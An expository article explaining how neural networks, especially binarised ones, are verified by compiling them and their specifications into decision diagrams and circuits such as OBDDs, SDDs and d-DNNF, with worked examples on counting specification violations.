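# Verifying neural networks by compiling them into decision diagrams and circuits

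## What does it mean to compile a network and its specification?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove statements about how the trained network behaves on every input in some set, rather than on a sample. Testing can show that an image classifier labels ten thousand pictures correctly, but not that it would label every slightly altered copy correctly, because there are far too many copies to try. Verification tools aim to provide guarantees that cover all such inputs, mostly for networks in safety-critical jobs such as aircraft collision avoidance.

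Most tools check each statement about a network from scratch, either by searching for a counterexample or by bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the values in each layer. Researchers in knowledge compilation, a subfield of artificial intelligence, instead translate a logical description once, even if that takes a lot of computation, into a form that makes later questions quick to answer. For a neural network, this means turning the network, together with the property it should have, into a graph or circuit of logical gates, then using the result to answer questions.

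### What a verifier has to decide

A verification problem consists of a network, an input region and a specification. The input region is the set of inputs to be checked, for instance every image that differs from a given one in at most five pixels. For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, that region contains about nine billion images. The specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, for example that the label must stay the same.

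The field's annual competition poses its problems in this form. Each instance consists of a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The output condition describes a violation of the desired property, so an input that meets both conditions is a counterexample. If no such input exists, the correct answer is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. Otherwise, the correct answer is "satisfiable" and the tool has to produce a counterexample. A correct answer earns ten points, and a wrong one loses 150.

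*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) writes the same thing as a formula. In qualitative verification, the verifier is given a network N, a precondition P and a postcondition Q that expresses the violation, and decides whether some x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). Quantitative verification counts such x or computes the fraction of the region they make up, and the competition's scoring does not accommodate answers of that kind.

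A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how often a network violates its specification. Marzari and colleagues take a toy network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the specification that its output never falls below 0. A verifier returns "satisfiable", meaning that some input violates the specification. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points violate it, or 87.7%, but the verifier would have returned the same answer if only one grid point had. That answer can't be used to rank two networks that both fail, and nearly all networks may fail. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue in *BDD4BNN* that a misclassified input almost surely exists close to a correctly classified one, so knowing that one exists is rather uninformative. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) add in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that designers usually claim their systems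 behave well with high probability, not always, and checking such a claim requires a number. They also count things other than errors, such as how often a salary recommendation changes when only the gender entry in the record changes.

Dividing the count by the size of the region gives a probability only if every input in the region is equally likely, as Baluta and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption fails for camera images, which are a tiny, unusual subset of all possible pixel patterns. Weighted counting, which gives each input its own probability, would fix this, but nobody knows the right weights. If an attacker chooses the input, even a rare violation matters, so the yes-or-no question of whether any violation exists is still the right one to ask.

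### Networks that are Boolean functions

A network is simplest to translate into logic when its inputs and the outputs of its neurons are all 0 or 1. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) study such networks in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. Each neuron uses a step activation, which means it adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The weights can be any real numbers. Because every neuron receives bits and outputs a bit, the whole network is a Boolean function, a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each string of input bits.

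Zhang and colleagues study a stricter type, the binarised neural network (BNN), whose weights as well as activations are all +1 or −1. Reading +1 as 1 and −1 as 0 turns its layers into Boolean functions too. More generally, Darwiche (2023) observes in *Logic for Explainable AI* that even a classifier that computes entirely with probabilities is, in essence, a function from instances to classes. If its features have finitely many values, a logical formula can describe each class exactly.

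Working with bits also avoids a problem with numerical tolerances, because a string of bits is either in the region or outside it. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification only up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" a slightly relaxed version of it.

The guarantee, however, covers only the binary network. According to Marzari and colleagues, binarising an ordinary network, or relaxing a binarised one, generally changes which inputs violate a property. So compiling a binary copy does not help if the original is the one deployed.

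Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a neuron small enough to check by hand. It has inputs A, B and C with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a bias of −0.52, so it outputs 1 exactly when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. One possible specification for this neuron is "if A is 1, the output is 1".

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output | Meets the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
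| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | yes |

Four of the eight inputs yield 1. When C is 0, either A or B is enough; when C is 1, the neuron needs both. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the neuron is the function

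f = (¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B).

The table does not record the neuron's weights. A second neuron with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 produces the same table, so the two are interchangeable for any question about which inputs lead to which outputs.

Exactly one input, A=1, B=0, C=1, violates the specification. The qualitative answer is therefore "yes, a violation exists" and the quantitative answer is 1. The violation rate is one in four as Marzari and colleagues define it, because they divide by the number of inputs that satisfy the precondition (here, A=1). It is one in eight under the formula of Baluta and colleagues, who divide by the number of all inputs. Percentages from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same denominator.

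An input violates the specification when the precondition A holds and the network outputs 0, which is the Boolean function A ∧ ¬f. This simplifies to A ∧ ¬B ∧ C, so there is exactly one violating input. Compiling a network and its specification does the same for larger networks. It translates the function that is true exactly on the violating inputs into a form that makes it easy to tell whether any exist and to count them. A truth table is enough for three input variables, but for 256 pixels it would have 2^256 rows, so the translation has to avoid writing out the table.

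### Why counting is harder than finding

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the work of solving them grows with their size, and four classes are relevant here. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does a violation exist?" is in NP because a violating input is such a proof, and running the network once checks it. coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "no" has such a proof, including whether a property holds on the whole region. #P contains the problems of counting how many candidates pass some quick check. PP contains the yes-or-no questions about whether more than half of the candidates pass such a check.

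*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) gives the model problem for each. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some input makes a Boolean circuit output 1, MajSAT is deciding whether most inputs do, and #SAT is counting how many do. Four of the example neuron's eight inputs make it output 1, so the answers are yes, no (four is only half) and 4.

Verification problems belong to the harder of these classes. Finding one violation in an ordinary network is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, and Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the violations is #P-complete. Counting is still hard when the network is restricted to bits. Baluta and colleagues show how to turn any logical formula into a binarised neural network (BNN) and a property with exactly as many satisfying inputs as the formula has, so counting for BNNs is at least as hard as #SAT. Shi and colleagues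 find the same gap in questions about robustness, which they define as the smallest number of input bits one must flip to change the classification. Deciding whether a given input has robustness at least k is coNP-complete, while comparing the average robustness over all inputs with a threshold is PP-hard.

Counting is at least as hard as finding, because a count shows whether there is anything to find, but finding one solution does not give the count. One multiplication and addition are enough to confirm that A=1, B=0, C=1 is a violation. Confirming that it is the only one means checking the other three inputs with A=1 as well, and in general no short proof of a count is known. Counting can be hard even when finding is easy. For a list of alternatives such as (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D), it is easy to find a satisfying input because it only has to satisfy one alternative. Counting them all requires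 correcting for inputs that satisfy several alternatives at once, and with hundreds of alternatives the number of corrections becomes unmanageable.

Random sampling can estimate a large violation rate well. But to give an estimate that is accurate relative to the true count, an algorithm must distinguish zero violations from one. Baluta and colleagues note that no fast randomised algorithm can do this for every network unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Marzari and colleagues count violations in ordinary networks, over a finite grid of inputs, by repeatedly splitting the region in half and running a standard verifier on each piece. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) therefore goes slightly too far in describing quantitative specifications as out of reach for verification methods that handle more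 general networks. Still, Marzari and colleagues' exact method already fails on moderately large networks, and beyond that they compute only bounds that hold with high probability.

### Which rule makes which question easy

Suppose the function is now a circuit of and-gates and or-gates, with negation applied only to the inputs. Logicians call this negation normal form. Every Boolean function has such circuits, so this form alone does not make hard questions about a function easy. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), Darwiche and Marquis imposed further rules on these circuits and recorded which operations take polynomial time under each combination of rules, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the circuit's size. They also recorded how much larger each rule can make the circuit.

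The most important rule is decomposability, which requires that the inputs of an and-gate share no variables. A circuit that follows this rule is in decomposable negation normal form (DNNF), and checking whether it is satisfiable takes a single pass from the circuit's inputs to its output. An or-gate is satisfiable if at least one of its inputs is, and an and-gate is satisfiable if all of its inputs are, because inputs that share no variables can be satisfied independently. Without decomposability, this reasoning fails on A ∧ ¬A, where each input is satisfiable but the whole formula is not.

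For counting, the circuit also needs determinism, meaning that no two inputs of an or-gate are ever true together. Decomposability and determinism together define the d-DNNF. The counting procedure multiplies at and-gates and adds at or-gates, so without determinism it can count the same case twice. In the example neuron, the fragment A ∨ B is true for three of the four combinations of A and B. But A and B are each true in two combinations, so adding their counts gives 4, with A=B=1 counted twice. Rewriting the fragment as A ∨ (¬A ∧ B) makes the two sides exclusive, and the sum becomes 2 + 1 = 3. The C=0 branch therefore contributes three inputs and the other branch, C ∧ A ∧ B, contributes one, for a total of 4, which agrees with the table.

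The counting procedure has to account for the fact that the bare A covers two combinations, since it leaves B open. A further rule, smoothness, does this by requiring the inputs of every or-gate to mention the same variables, so that A becomes A ∧ (B ∨ ¬B). Any d-DNNF can be made smooth in polynomial time, so the literature often leaves this step out. For example, *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (de Colnet, Szeider and Zhang, 2025) describes d-DNNFs simply as circuits that allow counting in linear time. In practice, the circuits are somewhat more restricted than the definition requires. *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing* (2026) lists the usual compilers, such as D4 and SharpSAT-TD, and notes that their or-gates all have the form "if x then this, else that" for a single variable x.

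Darwiche and Marquis show that no polynomial-time method can join two d-DNNFs with "and" unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. They could not settle whether a d-DNNF can be negated in polynomial time. Negating even one gate can break determinism, because ¬(A ∧ B) becomes ¬A ∨ ¬B, whose two sides can both be true. Some specifications need neither operation. To check "if A is 1, the output is 1", we can fix A at 1 in the circuit, which every form on the map permits, and count the input combinations that yield 1. Three of the remaining four do, so there is one violation. A region such as "at most five flipped pixels" cannot be expressed by fixing a few inputs, so the network's circuit has to be combined with a circuit for the region.

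Ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs) make merging possible. An OBDD is a directed graph in which each node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Each path ends at a terminal marked 0 or 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order, and identical parts of the graph appear only once. A node that tests x represents "x and the 1-branch, or not x and the 0-branch", so the diagram satisfies decomposability and determinism, which make counting easy. Negation swaps the two terminals. Two diagrams with the same variable order can be merged by traversing them together. For a fixed order, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so two networks behave identically exactly when their reduced diagrams are the same.

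Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) relax the OBDD's rule of testing one variable at a time. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026) defines them over a vtree, a binary tree with the variables at its leaves. At each branching of the tree, the diagram divides the possible values of the variables on the left into mutually exclusive cases that cover every possibility, and attaches to each case a function of the variables on the right. With A and B on the left and C on the right, the example neuron has three cases. The output is 1 if A and B are both 1, ¬C if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 if neither is. Negating the neuron's function keeps the same cases and negates the function attached to each, which gives 0, C and 1. SDDs over the same vtree can also be combined with "and" or "or" in polynomial time. If the vtree splits off a single variable at every step,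 the SDD reduces to an OBDD.

| Form | Rule | Satisfiability | Counting | "And" of two | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNF | parts of an and-gate share no variables | yes | no | no | no |
| d-DNNF | also, parts of an or-gate are never true together | yes | yes | no | open in 2002 |
| SDD | exclusive, exhaustive cases along one vtree | yes | yes | yes, with the same vtree | yes |
| OBDD | one variable at a time in one fixed order | yes | yes | yes, with the same order | yes |

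*"Yes" means in polynomial time; "no" means not in polynomial time unless P = NP.*

Forms that are easier to work with tend to be larger. Darwiche and Marquis call one form more succinct than another if it can always match the other's size up to a polynomial, but the other cannot always do the same. DNNF is more succinct than d-DNNF (under a standard assumption of complexity theory), and d-DNNF is more succinct than OBDD. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) recounts that SDDs, which were introduced after the map, can also be exponentially smaller than OBDDs. The paper's own result concerns structured d-DNNF, a form slightly more general than SDDs in which all the and-gates follow one vtree. This form still supports "and" in polynomial time, but some functions with small structured d-DNNF circuits have negations that require circuits of superpolynomial size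 in the same form. This is awkward for verification, because a violation is often the negation of a desired output.

Darwiche and Marquis advise users to list the operations they need and then choose the most succinct form that supports them all. A verifier that counts violations over different regions needs a form that supports counting, conjunction and negation, which partly explains why Zhang and colleagues chose OBDDs and Shi and colleagues chose SDDs.

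### One expensive translation, many cheap queries

"A Knowledge Compilation Map" describes compilation as an off-line phase, which does the hard work once, followed by an on-line phase, which reuses the result to answer many queries. According to the paper, a single satisfiability test does not justify compilation, so someone who wants to know only whether one image has a misclassified neighbour has little reason to compile. Compilation makes more sense for someone who wants to count such neighbours, or who has a hundred different questions about the same network.

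Compilation does not remove the difficulty. If it were always fast, #SAT would be easy, and a running time polynomial in the size of the circuit is little help when the circuit is enormous. Repeated use of the permitted operations can also produce a circuit that large. Joining two SDDs with s and t nodes takes time proportional to s times t, which is manageable for a single step, but Shi and colleagues warn that a long sequence of such steps may still take exponential time.

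Compilation is therefore practical only when the result is small enough to store, which it sometimes is. Shi and colleagues compiled a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones in 16-by-16 images with 98.74% accuracy. Its SDD had 5,900 nodes, for a function with 2^256 possible inputs. They then trained one architecture twice to tell ones from twos, changing only the random starting values. The two networks' test accuracies differed by little more than a percentage point, but their SDDs had 1,298 and 203 nodes.

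## How is a single neuron turned into a decision diagram?

Shi and colleagues compiled those networks one neuron at a time, turning each neuron into an OBDD and then combining the diagrams.

### Merging partial sums

The construction reads the inputs in a fixed order and keeps a running total. Cut to one decimal place, the example neuron's weights are 1.1, 0.9 and −1.0, and its bias is −0.5. Multiplying everything by ten gives whole numbers, and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when 11A + 9B − 10C is at least 5. After reading A, the running total is 0 or 11. After reading B, it is 0, 9, 11 or 20, and only C is left.

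| A | B | Running total | Output if C = 0 | Output if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The totals 9 and 11 can share one node that tests C, because in both cases the neuron outputs 1 if C is 0 and 0 if C is 1. A total of 0 leads straight to the terminal marked 0, because C can only lower the total and so it can never reach 5. A total of 20 leads straight to the terminal marked 1, because it stays above 5 even after subtracting 10 for C. The finished diagram has four decision nodes, one for A, two for B (one for each value of A) and one for C, whereas a full decision tree would have seven.

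*On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron* (Borowski and Choi, 2023) uses a simple test to decide whether a path can end early, without trying every combination of the unread inputs. The unread inputs contribute least to the total when those with negative weights are 1 and the rest are 0, and most when those values are swapped. The output must be 1 if the smallest contribution is enough to bring the total to the threshold, and 0 if even the largest is not.

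The order in which a diagram tests the inputs can affect its size. A neuron that outputs 1 when 2A + B + C is at least 2 needs three nodes if the diagram tests A first, because A = 1 makes the output 1 whatever B and C are. If the diagram tests B first and A second, it needs four. For the example neuron, every order gives four nodes.

### How large can the diagram get?

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, built diagrams of this kind for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as separate evidence and multiply the evidence together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with two classes and binary features, such a classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as a neuron does. According to Shi and colleagues, the method yields at most a constant times 2^(n/2) nodes for n binary inputs. The weights can be any real numbers.

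Two things limit the width of the diagram. Near the top, few inputs have been read, and i inputs have at most 2^i combinations of values, so there are at most 2^i running totals. Near the bottom, few inputs remain, and the n − i unread inputs can add at most 2^(n−i) different amounts. Each amount sets a cut-off, which is the running total that it would bring exactly to the threshold. If no cut-off lies between two running totals, they lead to the same outputs whatever the remaining inputs are, so the diagram can merge them. In the example, C adds either 0 or −10, which puts the cut-offs at 5 and 15, so the diagram can merge the totals 9 and 11, which both lie between them.

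With 2^(n−i) cut-offs there are at most 2^(n−i) + 1 groups of totals. This limit falls as the diagram reads more inputs, while the limit on the number of totals rises. The two limits meet halfway down the diagram, where each is about 2^(n/2). The smaller limit roughly halves with each level above or below that point, so its sum over all levels is a small multiple of 2^(n/2).

For 20 inputs, the bound is about a thousand instead of a million. For a neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a standard 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, the bound is about 10^118 instead of 10^236, which is still far too large to be practical.

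A different bound holds when the weights are integers, because every running total is then an integer between the sum of the negative weights and the sum of the positive ones. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Each level has at most W + 1 different totals. With n levels, the diagram therefore has O(nW) nodes, a bound that Shi and colleagues prove too. In the example, W is 11 + 9 + 10 + 5 = 35 and nW is 105, far more than the four nodes the diagram needs.

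Weights stored in a computer have finitely many digits, so multiplying them by a large enough constant makes them integers. The O(nW) bound therefore covers every neuron in practice, but this multiplication increases W. The example neuron's original two-decimal weights and bias become weights of 115, 95 and −105 and a threshold of 52, and W rises from 35 to 367. The diagram doesn't change, because the neuron still computes the same function. Each further decimal place makes W about ten times larger. Borowski and Choi therefore describe compilation for integer weights as pseudo-polynomial, meaning that the time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the weights, and so exponentially with the number of digits needed to write them.

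### Weights of +1 and −1

Binarised networks, which Zhang and colleagues analyse, avoid this growth because every weight is +1 or −1. When the inputs are also +1 or −1, each one adds +1 to the sum if it has the same sign as its weight and −1 if it doesn't. If m of the n inputs match their weights, the sum is 2m − n, so comparing the sum with a threshold is the same as checking whether at least k inputs match, for some whole number k. If a fractional bias makes k fractional, k can be rounded up because the number of matches is always whole.

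A condition of this form is a cardinality constraint, which requires at least k of n given literals (variables or their negations) to be true. A diagram can check it by tracking only how many literals so far are true and how many are false. It can stop with output 1 at the kth true literal, or with output 0 at the (n − k + 1)th false literal, when k true literals are no longer possible. Until it stops, the true count is between 0 and k − 1 and the false count is between 0 and n − k. Each combination of the two counts needs its own node, so there are k(n − k + 1) decision nodes.

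The example neuron is one such case, since it outputs 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. Here n is 3 and k is 2, so the formula gives 2 × 2 = 4 nodes, as before. A neuron that reads 784 pixels and requires 392 matches needs 392 × 393 = 154,056 nodes. No other value of k gives a larger diagram for that number of inputs, and the order of the inputs doesn't affect the size, since all of them count equally. A computer can easily store a diagram that large, so a single neuron is not the obstacle to compiling a binarised network.

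### How many digits does a neuron need?

For neurons with ordinary weights, Shi and colleagues trained each neuron normally and then cut off the later digits of its weights. A neuron with 256 inputs classified 97.8% of the test examples correctly when its weights kept one digit, and 98.6% when they kept two. With five digits, all ten runs exceeded the available memory.

The O(nW) bound makes that failure unsurprising. If the 256 weights had an average size of 0.5, W would be about 1,280 and nW about 330,000 at one decimal place, compared with about 12.8 million and 3.3 billion at five. Running out of memory doesn't rule out a small diagram, though, because a compiler may need far more nodes during construction than remain after merging. The accuracies suggest that the later digits contributed little to performance, at least for this neuron on this task.

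As with a binarised copy of a network, the guarantee covers only the shortened neuron, even if that neuron is accurate on test data. The example neuron computes the same function with one decimal place as with two. But removing all the decimals changes the weights to 1, 0 and −1 and the bias to 0, so the neuron outputs 1 whenever A − C is at least 0. This changes the output for two of the eight inputs, including A=1, B=0, C=1, the only input for which the original neuron violates the specification "if A is 1, the output is 1". The shortened neuron satisfies the specification for every input, so checking its diagram would certify a property that the original neuron doesn't have.

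Truncating n weights and a bias to d decimal places changes each by less than 10^(−d), so it changes the weighted sum by less than (n + 1) × 10^(−d). An input keeps its output if its original sum is at least that far from the threshold. For 256 inputs and two decimal places, the distance is 2.57, which may leave many inputs uncertain. The simplest remedy is to deploy the truncated neuron instead of the original.

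### Learning a diagram from the neuron's outputs

*Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) instead uses boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak rules, each somewhat better than guessing, into an accurate one. The training examples are inputs labelled with the neuron's output, and each weak rule looks at a single input variable. The algorithm assembles these rules into a decision diagram without having to search the n! possible orders of n variables for a good one.

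The size of this diagram depends on the margin ρ, the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over all inputs, relative to the total size of the weights. If the margin is large, some single input always predicts the neuron's output noticeably better than chance, even after the algorithm puts more emphasis on the examples it still gets wrong, so few rounds are enough. The size is O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)), which is polynomial as long as the margin doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. For a neuron with n equal weights, however, this bound can be much larger than the exact diagram. The margin can be as small as about 1/n, in which case the bound grows roughly like n^6, whereas the exact diagram for a cardinality constraint never has more than about n²/4 nodes.

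The diagram is certain to match the neuron only if the training examples include all 2^n combinations of input values. That is feasible for a neuron in a convolutional network that reads a small patch of an image, since a 3-by-3 patch of black and white pixels has only 512 possible contents. The paper's experiments compare gate counts on ten small convolutional networks. Covering every combination is infeasible for a neuron with 256 inputs, let alone 784. If the algorithm learns from a sample instead, the theory limits only the diagram's error rate on the sampled inputs. On other inputs, the diagram may output 1 where the neuron outputs 0, or the reverse, so proving that the diagram satisfies a specification proves nothing about the neuron.

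Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, also allow some errors to keep the diagram small. They study tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers, in which each feature may depend on one other feature as well as on the class, and show how to efficiently compute a polynomial-size OBDD that approximates the classifier. The error is the probability that the diagram and the classifier disagree on an input drawn from a given distribution. The diagram can therefore be used to estimate the violation rate under that distribution, but it can't rule out violations, because it may be wrong on the rare inputs that violate the specification.

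### Bounds that tighten as the compiler runs

Borowski and Choi's method keeps the original weights and makes no errors, but it may leave the output undecided for some inputs. It searches for partial settings of the inputs that already determine the output. In the example with weights of 11, 9 and −10, the sum could be as low as −10, which is 15 below the threshold. Setting A to 1 raises this minimum by 11 and setting C to 0 raises it by 10, which is enough to make the output 1 whatever B is. Such a partial setting is called a prime implicant if no input can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee. The same reasoning shows that A=0, C=1 guarantees an output of 0.

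These two settings cover two inputs each, so at least two and at most six of the eight inputs yield 1. For the specification "if A is 1, the output is 1", the two inputs with A=1 and C=0 are certain to comply and the two with A=1 and C=1 are still undecided, so there are between zero and two violations. Branching on B settles the remaining inputs. In total, four inputs yield 1 and one violates the specification.

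The order of the search matters a great deal for larger neurons. The method always expands the partial setting closest to determining the output, and it branches on the unread input with the largest absolute weight. This order finds short settings first, and a setting that leaves r inputs open covers 2^r complete settings at once.

Borowski and Choi tried this on a neuron with 784 inputs that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They plotted lower and upper bounds on how many of the roughly 10^236 possible images it labels as a one. The bounds converged to about 4.57 × 10^235, or 45%. A simple depth-first search that took the pixels in their natural order had to search nearly the whole decision tree before its bounds became tight. The neuron was probably easier to analyse than its 784 inputs suggest, because the training method heavily penalised non-zero weights, which usually makes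 many weights exactly zero.

Tight bounds on the count can still leave open whether any violation exists. If the search has settled 99% of all possible images, about 10^234 remain, and a violation could be among them. Real images of digits are such a small part of the total that they could all be among them too.

The search tree also never merges branches, so it may analyse the same remaining problem many times. Boyce and Choi (2025), in *Anytime Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDS*, compile to decision diagrams instead. An "anytime" algorithm has a usable result whenever it is interrupted. An abstract from Choi's university, *Compilation of Binary Neurons to OBDDs* (2025), describes what is almost certainly the same compiler. As it runs, it produces pairs of OBDDs, an inner one that is 1 only where the neuron is certain to output 1, and an outer one that is 0 only where the neuron is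 certain to output 0. The two get closer as compilation continues.

A verifier can use such a pair before compilation has finished. For the specification "if A is 1, the output is 1", it first looks for an input with A=1 on which the outer diagram gives 0. Any such input is a real violation. If there is none, it checks whether the inner diagram gives 1 on every input with A=1. If so, the specification holds. The compiler has to continue only if both checks are inconclusive. Among inputs with A=1, the number on which the outer diagram gives 0 is a lower limit on the number of violations, and the number on which the inner diagram gives 0 is an upper limit. These limits are certain, unlike an error rate measured on a sample.

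According to the abstract, the compiler can handle neurons with over a thousand features, compared with dozens for other compilers. The comparison presumably excludes compilers that shorten the weights first, since Shi and colleagues compiled neurons with 256 inputs that way. The claim also can't mean that the compiler can handle every neuron of that size, because compiling a single neuron into an OBDD is NP-hard in general. On a hard neuron, the compiler may run out of time or memory while the two diagrams still differ widely.

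## How are a whole network and its specification combined into one diagram?

A specification concerns the network's final output, which usually depends on many neurons that read the same inputs. A compiler therefore has to combine the neurons' diagrams into one that depends only on the network's inputs. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, a network with three input bits, two hidden neurons (y₁ and y₂) and two classes. y₁ is 1 if at least one of ¬x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true, and y₂ is 1 if at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. The network chooses class 1 if y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0, and class 2 otherwise.

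Suppose the input region contains 110 and the three inputs that differ from it in one bit, and the specification is that all four get the same label.

| x₁x₂x₃ | y₁ | y₂ | Class | In the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

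The only input that violates the specification is 100. Researchers have found three ways to build a diagram that gives this answer without listing every input. They can join the neurons' circuits, learn the diagram from the network's outputs, or compile the network one layer at a time.

### Joining the neurons' circuits

Shi and colleagues turn each neuron into a circuit and connect the circuits as the neurons are connected. The combined circuit computes the network's function, but it is usually not tractable, even if every neuron's circuit is. In the example, class 1 is y₁ ∧ ¬y₂, and both sides of this and-gate depend on all three inputs, which breaks decomposability. The neuron y₁ is 1 for seven of the eight inputs, and y₂ is 0 for four of them. If we treated the two as independent, we would count 7/8 × 4/8 × 8 = 3.5 inputs in class 1, but there are three.

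The compiler repairs this by rebuilding the circuit from the bottom up as an SDD. It starts with an SDD for each input variable and works through the gates in order. At each gate, it applies "and", "or" or "not" to the SDDs already built for the gate's inputs, which gives an SDD for the gate's output. The last gate's SDD represents the whole network. In the example, the compiler negates the SDD for y₂ and joins the result to the SDD for y₁, which gives x₂ ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃). This function is true for three inputs, which is the correct number.

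A verifier can add the region and the specification after compiling the network. An input is in the region if at least two of x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ are true, so the region can also be represented as an SDD. Conjoining this SDD with the negation of class 1 leaves only the input 100. The network's SDD covers all inputs, so the verifier can reuse it for other regions.

The networks that Shi and colleagues compiled this way were convolutional, so each neuron reads only a small patch of the previous layer. A 3-by-3 filter moves across the 16-by-16 image in steps of two pixels and produces a 7-by-7 grid of bits. A 2-by-2 filter reduces this to a 3-by-3 grid, and one output neuron reads those nine bits. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so each is easy to compile, and Shi and colleagues could use the exact neuron compiler without shortening any weights. They report that preliminary work by Choi and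 others in 2019, which used the same neuron compiler, handled only dozens of features.

The method can also handle max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each patch, because the largest of several bits is their logical OR. Shi and colleagues left these layers out because the filters had already made the image small enough. They trained the networks with smooth activations and replaced those activations with step functions before compiling, so the guarantee again covers only the networks with step activations.

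The weakness of this approach is that the compiler can run out of memory on an intermediate SDD even when the final one would be small. It has to represent every hidden neuron as a function of the original inputs, and that function has to cover all possible inputs, even if only a few thousand of them matter for the verification.

### Learning the diagram from questions

*Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning* (Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2019) builds an OBDD by querying the network instead of composing its neurons. The method is based on Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning finite automata and uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the network's output on one input. An equivalence query checks whether the current diagram agrees with the network on the whole region. For this check, the method translates the diagram, the network and the region into logical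 formulas, and a SAT solver searches for an input in the region on which the diagram and the network disagree. If the solver finds one, the learner uses it to correct the diagram. Otherwise, the diagram is finished.

In the example, the learner might start with a diagram that always outputs class 1. The solver returns 100, which the network puts in class 2. Membership queries on similar inputs show that flipping x₂ changes the class, so the learner proposes a diagram with a single node that outputs class 1 exactly when x₂ is 1. This diagram is correct for all four inputs in the region, so the learner stops.

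The finished diagram is wrong for 011, which is outside the region. Such errors are allowed and can make the diagram smaller, but a verifier then has to join the diagram to the region before counting. Otherwise it would find four inputs with x₂ = 0 and report four violations instead of one.

According to Zhang and colleagues, learning a diagram with n nodes and m variables takes n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log(m) membership queries. A diagram with 10,000 nodes would need about 600 million membership queries and 10,000 equivalence queries. Each membership query takes little computation, but each equivalence query is a hard verification problem. The number of queries depends on the size of the finished diagram, so large intermediate diagrams are not the problem here. But the learner makes almost no use of what is known about the network's structure. Zhang and colleagues say the method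 was limited to relatively small regions and to toy networks, such as one with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs.

### Compiling one block at a time

Zhang and colleagues based their 2021 tool BDD4BNN on the structure of binarised networks, and later extended it into BNNQuanalyst. Both tools treat a network as a chain of blocks. Each internal block adds up its weighted inputs, rescales the sums and converts each one to +1 or −1. The output block computes a score for each class and picks the highest.

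The rescaling step, called batch normalisation, involves real numbers, but they disappear in the translation. For each neuron, it subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a factor α and adds a constant γ. With m of its n inputs matching their weights, the neuron's weighted sum is again 2m − n, so with a bias b it outputs +1 exactly when

α(2m − n + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

If α is positive, this is equivalent to m ≥ ½(n + μ − b − γσ/α). Rounding up the right-hand side gives a cardinality constraint. If α is negative, the inequality reverses, and the constraint sets a minimum number of mismatches instead. If α is zero, the output is constant.

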